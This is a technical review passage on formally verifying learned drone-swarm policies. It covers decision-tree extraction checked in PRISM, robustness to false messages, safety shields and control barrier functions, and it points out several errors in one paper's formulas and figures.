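Farooq and Iqbal define team_aware as true if at least one other drone sends the code m_found within 10 steps of the discovery. Training produces 128 numbered codes, none of which is labelled "found", so a person has to choose one. They don't say which code they chose or how. The numbering is arbitrary, so someone would have to choose again for each newly trained team.

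Choosing the wrong code can make the property true or false for the wrong reason. If drones also send the chosen code when they turn at the edge of the grid, the model checker will count those messages as awareness. If the team has several codes for a discovery, the model checker will miss some genuine reports. This is realistic, since in the forerunner system with 16 codes, four were sent mainly with discoveries. A drone might also react to the news by flying to the target without sending m_found. Even with the right code, a team of seven counts as "aware" if just one other drone does.

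The printed formula has a separate fault. Its outer ◇ requires "found ⇒ ◇ team_aware" to hold at only one step. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so this one holds at any step when no drone has found a target, and every run that starts before a discovery satisfies the property immediately. Farooq and Iqbal report the property as satisfied, but the formula would have to begin with □ ("at every step") to express what they describe.

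An engineer can avoid interpreting codes by stating the property in terms of behaviour, for example that a second drone comes within sensing range of the target within 10 steps. Contracts such as the one about m_avoid are also less vulnerable to misinterpreted codes. If the engineer picks the wrong code, the proof about the sender or the receiver will probably fail. But if both proofs succeed, the drones are still as safe as claimed, because both proofs concern the same code and the conclusion concerns the drones' positions.

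### Lost, delayed and false messages

The analysis so far assumes that every message arrives intact. A lost message has the same effect as a missing link in the communication graph, so a proof that covers all graphs also covers losses. However, a loss can affect only one direction of a link, which raises the number of graphs for five drones from 2¹⁰ to 2²⁰. Delays add to the state because the verifier has to track messages still in transit. If messages can be up to three steps late, each drone's last three codes alone have about 2.1 million combinations. To cover false messages, X has to contain every code the sender could transmit.

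*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2022) proposes a defence that limits what false messages can do. "Certifiably" means that the paper proves a theorem about the defence. In a team of N agents, an attacker may change the messages from up to C senders in any way. The defence requires C < (N − 1)/2, so that most of the messages an agent receives are genuine. The agent trains on random subsets of k messages. When deployed, it runs its policy on every subset of that size and takes the action chosen most often.

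With five drones, all in range, each receives four messages, and the limit allows one false one. If k = 1, the policy runs four times, and the false message affects only one vote. Any action with two or more votes therefore has the support of at least one genuine message. In general, the winning action needs more than

(N−1 choose k) − (N−1−C choose k)

votes, which is the number of subsets that contain a false message. With nine agents, two false senders and k = 2, that means at least 14 of 28 votes. An agent can check this condition at each step, and the guarantee lapses when it fails.

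The limit becomes strict when drones move apart. A drone that receives only two messages can tolerate no false ones, because one would be half the total.

The theorem guarantees a "benign" action, meaning one that the policy might choose from k genuine messages, but such an action can still be unsafe. If one of four neighbours correctly reports an obstacle and the other three have not detected it, then with k = 1 "go ahead" wins by three votes to one, even without an attacker, and counts as benign. The defence relies on genuine messages containing overlapping information, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller k improves robustness but restricts what agents can share. For continuous actions, the agent takes the median instead of a vote, and the theorem guarantees only a value within the range of the benign ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of 45 mph, which is safe if 40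 and 50 are. But if half of the genuine messages suggest passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the middle of the range leads into the obstacle.

In experiments with nine agents collecting food and ten managing inventories, the defended agents earned about as much reward with one or two false senders as with none. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. The honest agents in both tasks used fixed protocols, and only an additional image classification task used learned messages. The theorem also takes the agent's history as given. In a recurrent policy, an earlier false message might remain in the hidden state and influence every later vote.

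More recent methods do not provide a stronger guarantee for a finished neural policy. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) trains an adversary to block the few channels a team depends on most, then retrains the team to cope without them. It supports the improvement with experiments, not a proof.

*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) adds a filter to an already trained policy for three drones flying in a V. The filter learns what normal messages look like from 100 simulated flights and replaces unusual ones with an average of recent values or a continuation of their trend. It needs no examples of attacks, but a false message that resembles normal traffic can pass through. Some of its checks, such as whether a reported position fits the previous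 velocity, need messages with a known meaning, so they would not work on learned codes. However, Rudzītis and Chiumento found that features measuring only how much the data changed between steps detected anomalies almost as well as their best combination.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a convergence result for agents that train together. The agents compare information relayed over two links to identify reliable messages. If the communication graph has enough redundant paths and the attacker can alter only messages, the agents' parameters converge to the same values as they would without an attack. The proof requires linear function approximation, which excludes neural networks, and it does not cover false messages that arrive after training.

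## Can a decision tree that imitates the network be verified in its place?

Memory, attention and learned messages make it harder to follow a drone's network through a whole run. Farooq and Iqbal therefore train a decision tree to imitate the network, and verify the tree instead. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as "is the nearest drone within 2 cells?". Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which names an action.

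A tree's individual decisions are easy to verify. The tests on the path to a leaf are a short list of inequalities, so a program can check whether any leaf that outputs "up" can apply to a drone in the top row. The work grows with the number of leaves, whereas checking a network with n ReLUs could require up to 2ⁿ cases.

Whole runs remain hard to verify, even with a tree. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that verifying the safety of a tree-controlled system is undecidable even with the simplest dynamics, and PSPACE-complete for a limited run. Akintunde and colleagues proved a comparable hardness result for memoryless networks over a limited run. Farooq and Iqbal can check their trees because their drones move on a finite grid, whose states a model checker can explore.

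### Trees that replace the network

Turning a trained network into a simpler policy is called policy extraction. The obvious way is to record what the network does in many situations and fit a tree to the records. But once the tree makes a mistake, it may enter situations that the network never reaches, so the records contain no examples of them.

VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by letting the current tree act. It looks up what the network would have done in each state the tree visits, adds those answers to the data and trains a new tree. It also draws more examples from states where a wrong action is costly. The weight of a state s is

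V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes played perfectly, while a tree trained without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For five game states, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the input could change without changing the tree's action, which took under 2.9 seconds per state. The verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds to do this for a neural policy on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

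Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses a simplified Pong in which the player's paddle faces a wall. The tree had a perfect score in simulation, but the verifier found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Either adding one question to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer removed the fault, and the verifier then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they point out that they could not tell whether it had others.

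In a team, one robot's error can spoil another's correct move. If each of five trees matches its network in 97.9% of decisions and the errors are independent, all five match in only about 90% of steps. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows a team's trees together, one level at a time. Before extending one agent's tree, the algorithm predicts what the other trees will do and drops training examples in which too few of them would act correctly. In three simulated environments, these trees coordinated better than trees trained separately.

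VIPER and MAVIPER produce trees meant to be deployed in place of the network, which is why Milani and colleagues measured how well the trees performed. Farooq and Iqbal want to draw conclusions about the network, so they need both a proof about the tree and a reason to believe that the result also holds for the network.

### From the network to a PRISM model

Farooq and Iqbal compute 50 candidate features from what a drone observes and receives, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range. They then fit a decision tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded pairs of a situation and the network's action in it. The trees apply up to 15 tests in a row and have between 1,800 and 4,200 nodes. A tree has no hidden state, so it can reflect the network's memory only to the extent that the features do.

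Software translates each tree into the language of the model checker PRISM, where every leaf can become a rule. With simplified names, a rule might read

`near<=2 & code=17 -> 0.96:(act'=left) + 0.04:(act'=up);`

The condition lists the answers that lead to the leaf. The numbers are probabilities that reflect the leaf's purity, which is the share of its training examples in which the network chose the leaf's main action. In this example, the network moved left in 96% of them. The model therefore contains a randomised version of the tree, in which noise at the leaves represents the cases where the tree and the network differ.

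The noise matches how often these differences occur, but not necessarily their pattern. Suppose the network makes a dangerous move in 2% of the situations at some leaf, and a collision takes three such moves in a row. If the model draws independently at each step, the calculated risk is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But if the drone stays in a situation where the network always makes the dangerous move, the risk is close to 2%. Farooq and Iqbal report that their results changed by less than 0.1 percentage points when they tested sensitivity to leaf purity, but varying the amount of noise would not show whether the errors repeat.

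PRISM doesn't check the whole team at once. Each model contains two drones, and the statistical model estimated from 1,000 simulated runs replaces the others. To get from pairs to the team, Farooq and Iqbal use the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(some pair collides) ≤ Σ P(pair i, j collides).

Five drones form ten pairs, so if each pair collides in at most 0.03% of runs, the team collides in at most 0.3%. To keep this bound within 1%, the average pair may collide in at most 0.1% of runs. A team of seven has 21 pairs, which lowers that limit to about 0.05%. The bound holds even if collisions between different pairs are not independent, although Farooq and Iqbal write of "union-bound independence". However, each pair's collision probability must be correct for that pair within the full team,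 which depends on the statistical model of the other drones.

The union bound also needs a property that can be checked one pair of drones at a time, which isn't possible for connectivity. Farooq and Iqbal report that the network stays connected in 94.3% of runs but give no decomposition that would produce this figure from two-drone models, so it is unclear what PRISM verified.

### What PRISM found

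For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of sampled situations, a share Farooq and Iqbal call fidelity. Trees that read only the 14 raw observations reached 78.2%. Adding engineered spatial features raised fidelity to 89.4%, adding communication features raised it to 94.7%, and adding task features raised it to 97.9%. Fidelity was 98.2% for three drones and 96.8% for seven.

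Farooq and Iqbal wrote 18 properties, five about safety, six about progress and seven about cooperation, and report that the five-drone team meets 16. All five safety properties hold, including a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%. The team misses the other two properties because it captures all three targets within 200 steps in 43.8% of runs instead of the required 50%, and divides roles in 68.8% instead of the required 75%.

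The count of 16 should probably be lower. One property requires the team to capture at least three targets in at least 70% of runs, and Farooq and Iqbal count it as met. Another requires the team to capture all targets in at least 50% of runs, and they count it as failed because the team did so in only 43.8%. But there are only three targets, and they evaluate every property over 200 steps, so both requirements concern the same event. Unless the two formulas count captures differently, one of these verdicts is wrong. The same uncertainty affects the network, whose reported task success rate is 73.8%, although it captured all targets in only 48.2% of the simulated runs used for comparison.

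Another property requires every episode to end, which the rules of the task guarantee. A third is the faulty formula about the team becoming aware of a target.

Verification took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours and 46 minutes for seven. Farooq and Iqbal summarise this as 3.8 × N^2.9 minutes for N drones, but that formula gives about 404 minutes for five drones. Replacing 3.8 with about 0.7 would bring the formula much closer to all three measurements.

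The model of each pair also appears to get larger as the team grows. From three drones to seven, the number of pairs rises sevenfold but the running time rises twelvefold, and the memory needed for one pair's model increases from 0.8 to 12.4 gigabytes. Farooq and Iqbal expect to need a further, hierarchical decomposition beyond seven or eight drones. Their method avoids the growth of the full joint state space, but it has not yet been shown to work for a large swarm.

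### Are discrete messages easier to imitate?

Farooq and Iqbal repeated the procedure for five drones that were trained with TarMAC and CommNet and exchange continuous messages. Because PRISM needs a finite number of states, they grouped the message vectors into 128 clusters and used the cluster numbers as codes.

| System | Messages | Task success | Fidelity | Properties reported met | Verification time |
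|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB | 128 codes | 73.8% | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 min |
| TarMAC | continuous | 71.8% | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 h 12 min |
| CommNet | continuous | 70.2% | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 h 48 min |

The gap in fidelity more likely arises because the trees compare one number at a time with a threshold. A tree may need a great many questions to reproduce a decision that depends on a combination of 64 numbers, while a question about a single code can be enough. The paper instead attributes the gap to information that vectors lose at the boundaries between clusters. But in one of its own tests, trees that read the continuous vectors directly, without clusters, reached only 85.1%. If clustering caused the loss, these trees should have done clearly better.

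The three systems also differ in how they combine messages and in what their training rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discrete messages, although Farooq and Iqbal argue that it does because the systems succeed about equally often. A stricter test would train the same network with and without a codebook. The results also come from a single task, which may limit how far they generalise. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge a similar limit in their paper on the forerunner system, which used one synthetic environment. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a small codebook probably helps if an engineer intends to imitate a policy with a tree and check the tree in PRISM.

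### From the tree to the network

Farooq and Iqbal give a formula for how far the network's collision probability can exceed the tree's, which they derive by comparing two runs. In the formula, p is the tree's collision probability, ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network disagree, and H is the number of steps.

1. Start one team flown by the tree and one flown by the network from the same placement, with the same outcome for every other random event.
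2. As long as both policies choose the same actions, the two runs are identical. If the network's run ends in a collision and the tree's does not, there must be a first step at which they disagree.
3. By the union bound, the probability of any disagreement in H steps is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is Hε.

The network's collision probability is therefore at most

p + Hε.

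This holds only if ε is the average rate of disagreement along the runs of one of the two policies, rather than on some other set of situations.

With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. However, 4.2 is also the average number of times that one drone's tree and network disagree in a full-length episode. For five drones the average would be 21, so in most runs the tree-controlled and network-controlled teams soon stop following the same course.

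The tree's collision probability is 0.7 percentage points below the limit of 1%. To fit within that margin, Hε must be at most 0.007, which requires a fidelity of at least 99.9965%, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. If each of five drones may disagree, the required fidelity rises to 99.9993%. Allowing the tree 20 questions in a row instead of 15 raised fidelity only to 98.3%, still far below either requirement, and verification took 71% longer.

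Most disagreements presumably do no harm. Farooq and Iqbal found that about 68% happen when a drone has at least three others in range, and only 7% when another drone is within a distance of 2. They think this is why the tree and the network have such similar safety results. But the bound would still be too loose to be useful even if only the 7% counted, because one drone would contribute 0.07 × 4.2, or about 29 percentage points. A proof also can't ignore the other 93%, because even a harmless disagreement leaves the drones in different cells than they would otherwise have occupied, and they may collide later.

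An imitation with high fidelity can also fail completely, because fidelity counts every decision equally and safety may depend on very few. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the best policy walks left and takes an exit just before the end. An imitation that always walks left disagrees with this policy only at the exit. With a time limit of 300 steps, its fidelity is about 99.7%, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. An imitation that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, but earns nearly the full reward from a second prize at the other end.

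The theory behind VIPER suggests a more precise comparison. If the only "reward" is a penalty of 1 for the first collision, a lemma proved by Bastani and colleagues implies that the difference between the two collision probabilities is the sum, over the tree's run, of the risk each decision adds or removes if the network takes over afterwards. With 21 disagreements per episode, the 0.7-point margin is enough if the tree's choice is safer than the network's by at most 0.033 points per disagreement on average. But calculating that average requires the network's collision risk from each of those situations, and the tree was supposed to make analyzing the network unnecessary.

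Since the bound doesn't help, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with PRISM's. The last column of the table is the 95% margin of error, also in percentage points.

| Property | Required | Tree model | Network, simulated | Difference in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
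| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.68 |

The paper states that the safety differences all lie within the 95% intervals, but by these figures every difference exceeds its margin, though only just for collisions. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the PRISM model and the simulated network do seem to behave differently. All six differences favour the network. The union bound may partly explain the safety differences, since it counts a run more than once if several pairs collide.

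The small differences for the three safety properties might reasonably reassure an engineer. But the comparison omits deadlock and connectivity, so it gives no evidence that two of the five safety results hold for the network. Any evidence it gives for the other three comes from simulating the network, which an engineer can do without a tree.

Farooq and Iqbal also state a worst-case error of 1.68 percentage points and conclude that the total remains below the 1% limit. This cannot be right, because the error alone exceeds the limit, and adding it to the 0.3% gives 1.98%.

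### Intervals instead of estimates

Farooq and Iqbal describe what they verify as a probabilistic abstraction with three sources of error: the disagreement between tree and network, the noise at the leaves, and the estimated behaviour of the other drones. They do not claim that their results are conservative bounds. To strengthen the guarantees, they propose interval models and assume-guarantee contracts about messages.

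An interval Markov chain, as *Parametric Verification* (2019) defines it, has a range of probabilities for each transition between states, where an ordinary Markov chain has a single probability. The probabilities chosen from the ranges must still add up to 1. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM users can write a range such as [0.85, 0.95] in place of a number, and the analysis covers every probability the ranges allow.

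Suppose simulation suggests that a neighbouring drone has a 4% chance of entering a contested cell, but the data are compatible with anything from 2% to 6%. Over two such encounters, the 4% estimate gives a collision risk of 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%. The interval model gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.94² ≈ 11.6%, which is valid as long as the true probability is between 2% and 6% in both encounters.

For the grid task, Farooq and Iqbal propose 99% confidence intervals around the estimated action probabilities. They project, but have not shown, that these would be 0.03 to 0.05 wide and would raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%, with two to three times the running time. The projected widths look too small. At the reported median of 87 samples per situation, the method they name, Clopper-Pearson, gives an interval from 0 to about 0.059 for an action that never occurs, and one almost 0.3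 wide for an action that occurs half the time. The projected bound is only 0.2 percentage points below the limit, so wider intervals could easily push it over.

If each of the 48 situations had an interval for each of the five actions, there would be 240 intervals, and at 99% confidence two or three of them would miss the true value on average. To have 95% confidence that all 240 are right, a simple correction would require about 99.98% confidence for each, which would make the intervals wider still.

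*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives probabilistic guarantees for interval models learned from samples, so the general approach has a sound basis. It also identifies a complication that would arise here. If a transition's probability range starts at zero and ends above it, as for an action that never appeared in the samples, the model leaves open whether the transition exists. Verifying complex properties of unlimited runs then becomes similar to solving a game. A collision within 200 steps is a simple enough property that PRISM's usual step-by-step calculation still works.

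Better intervals would address only one of the three sources of error, the estimated behaviour of the other drones. They would give an upper bound, with a stated confidence, for a team controlled by decision trees, but that bound would not account for differences between the trees and the network. Contracts have the same limitation if their proofs are about trees.

### Could PRISM use the network directly?

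A model checker can also build a finite model by running the network itself on each state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this by connecting a trained policy to the model checker Storm. The model contains the network's own decisions, so there is no imitation error.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) extends this to several agents. It adds a variable for whose turn it is and queries that agent's policy. The method requires the agents to move one after another and to choose each action from the current, fully observed state.

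Farooq and Iqbal reject this approach because it "cannot handle decentralized communication". The published tools do have this limitation, but it may not be inherent to the approach. A model can represent simultaneous moves as turns if the drones choose one by one and the grid updates only after the last choice. The state can include discrete messages, and a program can pass each network only what its drone would observe. A modern computer can easily run two networks on each of 160,000 states.

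Memory is the more serious obstacle, because the drones' recurrent policies have far too many possible hidden states to list. A designer who trained the drones without memory, or with only a few bits of it, might be able to check pairs of the actual networks this way. It is an open question whether such drones would perform as well.

### What the tree is good for

The most direct way to close the gap is to run the tree on the drones instead of the network. A proof about the tree then applies to the policy on board, and the noise at the leaves is no longer needed. The behaviour of the other drones would have to be estimated again, from runs in which they use trees too. Each drone would also have to be able to compute every feature in flight from its own observations and messages.

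Flying the tree instead of the network may reduce performance. In the PRISM model, the team captures all three targets in 43.8% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the simulated networks. In a simulated running task called half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. For many applications, a loss of this size would be acceptable in exchange for a policy that can be verified.

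*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) and its successor, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), also verify a simplified policy in place of the network, but they address the gap between the model and the real environment. Both learn the simplified policy together with a finite model of an unknown environment. They estimate from samples how far the model's behaviour can differ from the environment's, and use this estimate to carry properties proved in the model over to the environment with a stated confidence. The guarantee applies when the simplified policy is in control and does not extend to the original network.

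If the network stays on board, the tree can still help engineers find the network's faults. A model checker can identify rare situations that lead the tree into a collision, and an engineer can replay them with the network. Some will be faults of the tree alone, like the missed ball in the simplified Pong. Others may be faults of the network too, and so rare that random simulation would have taken a long time to find them.

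People can read parts of the tree, but hardly all of it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep trees with many nodes are not interpretable in practice, because a person cannot work through the calculation. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. These subtrees could show which features matter when drones are close together, including whether the choice depends on a message.

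They also suggest that users can replace the random starting positions in the PRISM model with their own and verify again without training new trees. This is risky when the drones start close together, because the tree learned from situations that follow random placements, and most of its disagreements with the network occur where drones are close together. A team that takes off from one corner would spend more time in those situations, so the tree's fidelity would probably fall below 97.9%, and the engineer should measure it again before verifying.

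A tree might also help to verify the network itself. Each leaf covers a region defined by inequalities, so a neural network verifier could check whether the network ever chooses a different action in that region. A tree with 4,200 nodes has about 2,100 leaves, which is a manageable number of checks. If the network always chooses the leaf's action, the leaf describes it exactly. Otherwise, the model could allow every action the network might take in that region, and the model checker would use the worst one each time. A collision bound for this model would also hold for the network, regardless of how closely the tree imitates it.

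Farooq and Iqbal do not try this, and it would not be simple. The questions would have to cover how the features are calculated and the hidden states that real histories produce. If the network deviates somewhere in most leaves, the model would allow so many actions that the worst case would almost certainly include a collision. The method would work best for a network trained from the start to behave like a tree.

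## Can a safety guard make proof of the policy unnecessary?

An engineer can also put a simpler component, called a guard, between the network and the motors, and leave the network unproved. In the general form that Garg and colleagues describe, the guard takes the robots' state and the action the network proposes, and returns a safe action. The proof has to show that the robots stay safe whatever the network proposes. It must cover the guard, the robots' motion and anything else in the air, but not memory, attention or learned messages, because these affect only the proposal.

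### Two drones head-on

Suppose two drones fly towards each other at 10 m/s each. Each can brake at 5 m/s², but its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond after its guard triggers. A drone covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 m during the delay and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so the two drones together need 24 m. If they must stay at least 2 m apart, both guards have to trigger by the time the gap shrinks to 26 m. If the guards check the gap only every 0.1 seconds, they have to trigger at 28 m, because the gap can shrink by 2 m between checks.

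These distances assume that both drones brake. If only one does, it needs 2.2 seconds and 12 m to stop, and the other flies 22 m in that time. If they start 26 m apart, they collide after about 1.5 seconds at a closing speed of about 13 m/s. Triggering the guard earlier does not help, because the second drone can still fly into one that has stopped. The guard would have to steer the drone out of the way, and its proof would have to cover everything the other drone might do in the meantime.

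A late message causes a similar failure. Suppose the second drone cannot sense the first and brakes only when it receives a warning. A delay of 0.2 seconds uses up the whole 2 m gap, and the drones collide if the delay is half a second. Triggering at 31 m is enough if the designer knows that no message takes longer than half a second, but no trigger distance can make up for a message that never arrives.

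A guard therefore needs a reliable measurement of the distance between robots. The drones in Farooq and Iqbal's grid task do not observe the distance to their neighbours, so their guards would need either another sensor or a position message whose meaning a designer has fixed.

### A shield computed from a finite model

At a gap of 20 m the drones have not collided, but at these speeds they can no longer avoid it. A guard has to keep them out of such states as well. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, define a shield as a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state of a finite model, so that every run stays safe. A program can compute one as follows:

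1. Start with all states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The remaining states are called winning. In each of them, the shield permits the actions that can lead only to winning states, and the network chooses among these. The winning states therefore form an inductive invariant under the shield. The calculation does not involve the network, so one shield works for any policy and can also protect the robots during training.

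Some shields permit a small risk to give the agent more freedom. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single simulated agent had to avoid slipping into lava. With shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent still violated the safety rule a few times during training. An agent without a shield also earned a reasonable reward, but it kept violating the rule throughout training.

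### A switch to a backup controller

An engineer can avoid computing a table for all states by proving that one simple backup controller is safe from a certain set of states. For a drone that can hover, the backup might brake hard and then stay put. Before each step, the guard predicts where the network's proposed action would lead. The drone carries out the action only if the backup would still be safe from there; otherwise, the backup takes over. This way, the drone always has a safe option. In the head-on example, the guard only has to check that the gap after the next step would still be large enough for both drones to stop.

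The argument holds only if the prediction is right, and Brorholt and colleagues point out that the method assumes a deterministic environment. To allow for wind, the guard would have to predict a range of next states and accept the action only if the backup works from all of them.

Switching to full braking is also abrupt. Garg and colleagues describe a smoother alternative, the predictive safety filter. At each step it searches for the smallest change to the network's action that keeps the robot safe for a fixed number of steps and leaves it in a region where it can remain safe. This takes more computation because the filter has to solve an optimisation problem each time. For teams, they describe a version of the backup method that switches only the robots that need it, but a central computer has to select those robots.

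### A control barrier function

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state, and the robots are safe as long as h is zero or more. The guard permits an action u in state x if

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so the robots cannot leave the safe set. Among the permitted actions, the guard selects the one closest to the network's proposal. For many vehicles ḣ depends linearly on the action, and this selection is then a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

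For the two drones, let d be the gap in metres and w the closing speed in metres per second. Full braking by both reduces w by 10 m/s², so they need w²/20 metres to stop. A suitable function is

h = d − 6 − w²/20,

where the 6 m consists of the required gap of 2 m and the 4 m that the drones fly before their brakes respond. If b is their combined braking, then ḣ = −w + wb/10. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

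b ≥ 10(1 − h/w).

The table shows the braking required while both drones are still flying at 10 m/s.

| Gap | h | Braking required of each drone |
|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 20 | none |
| 36 m | 10 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 31 m | 5 | 3.75 m/s² |
| 26 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | −6 | 6.5 m/s², more than the drones can manage |

The drones start to brake gently below 46 m instead of braking fully at 26 m. At 20 m no available action satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. Garg and colleagues warn that this can happen with hand-designed barrier functions, because the motors' limits are difficult to build into them.

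The simpler function h = d − 2 has this problem. It is positive when the gap is large enough and negative when it is too small, but its rate of change is −w, which does not depend on the braking at that moment. If two drones are still closing fast as h approaches zero, no action can satisfy the condition. The right sign in every state is therefore not enough to make h a barrier function.

### Guards that conflict

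With more robots, a guard can combine one barrier condition for each nearby robot in the same quadratic program. It may be possible to satisfy each condition alone but not all of them at once. For example, a drone might have to brake at 3 m/s² or more because of the drone ahead, but at no more than 1 m/s² because of one close behind. The proof no longer holds if the guard violates either condition. A guard computed for the whole team would have kept the drones out of this situation, but the joint state space grows exponentially with the number of drones.

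Brorholt and colleagues measured this growth on a line of cars in which each controlled car must stay less than 200 m behind the car ahead without hitting it. They stopped computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for each car took 3 seconds.

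Separate shields do not always exist. A car in the middle of the line cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by computing each car's shield under the assumption that the shield of the car behind prevents the crash. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption, so the reasoning is not circular. They computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten, and no safety violations occurred in the evaluation runs.

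Drones that meet in open space have no such natural order, and each may have to rely on the other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If 1 means entering a shared cell, a central shield can let either agent enter as long as the other stays out. If each agent instead has its own shield, which must keep the pair safe whatever the other agent chooses, both shields must forbid 1 and neither agent ever enters. If the second agent commits to 0, the first can be allowed to choose 1.

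Adalat and colleagues search for such commitments automatically. Their program writes one commitment per agent in temporal logic and checks that together they imply the team's safety rule. It then computes a shield on a finite model that tracks all the commitments. The shield permits each agent a set of actions, and every combination of permitted actions is safe. Because the program checks all the commitments at once, the agents can rely on each other without making the proof circular. The shields need no communication during operation if each agent can work out its permitted actions from its own observations.

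The tests covered six simulated tasks with two or three controlled agents. In three of them, separate shields without commitments could not enforce the chosen safety rule. In a warehouse task, for example, a robot carrying a shelf and another blocking its way sometimes had to move in the same step, and a separate shield could be left with no permitted action. In the other three tasks, commitments increased the reward, bringing it closer to that of a shielded team under central control.

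Searching for commitments is a large part of the work. For a line of three cars, two of them controlled, the program searched 12,001 sets of commitments and proved 22 of them safe. The reported training times exclude this search.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also gives each agent its own shield, in teams whose members see only part of the situation. With the better of its two types of shield, the agents had no collisions and still reached their targets at a high rate.

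### Guards that stop everything

In the head-on example, the two drones brake and then hover 2 m apart. Both guards allow them to hover there forever, and they will if each network keeps outputting a forward command.

A shield can prevent deadlock if the designer counts deadlocked states as unsafe. Adalat and colleagues do this for two trains that meet on a single track, so their shield has to hold one train back before the two block each other. Because deadlock is a property of the group, a swarm's shield again needs a model of all the robots or suitable commitments from each one.

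### When the guard is a neural network too

Barrier functions are hard to design by hand for complicated systems, so researchers also train neural networks to serve as barrier functions. Such a guard is only as reliable as its network, so someone has to verify that network too.

Zhang, Li and colleagues presented VSMANC (verified safe multi-agent neural control) at the AAAI conference in 2025, in *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*. They train a controller and a barrier function together, and all drones share the two networks. Training penalises the barrier function for having the wrong sign or violating the rate condition, and the controller for departing from a classical control method or heading away from its goal.

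The verifier Marabou then looks for states in which the barrier function has the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues add these counterexamples to the training data, retrain the barrier function and check again. With 32 drones on three kinds of map, retraining raised the safety rate from 0.90 or 0.91 to 0.99. After five rounds in the best setting, the safety rate was 0.998 with counterexamples from Marabou and 0.968 with counterexamples from random sampling.

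The safety rate is the average share of time a drone spends outside a danger zone around obstacles and other drones. A rate of 0.99 for 32 drones means an average of 0.32 drones are inside the zone at any moment. The zone includes a safety margin, so many of these cases are not collisions. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks with 8 drones and tested them with up to 1,024. In 20 simulated outdoor flights with ten drones, none collided.

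The proof covers much less than these tests. Under the theorem VSMANC relies on, the barrier function must be non-negative in all starting states, be negative in all dangerous ones, and satisfy the rate condition wherever it is non-negative. Marabou checks the first two requirements and also that the function is non-negative throughout the states designated as safe. It does not check the rate condition, the only requirement that concerns how the drones move. The function d − 2 would pass the same kind of check and still let the two drones collide.

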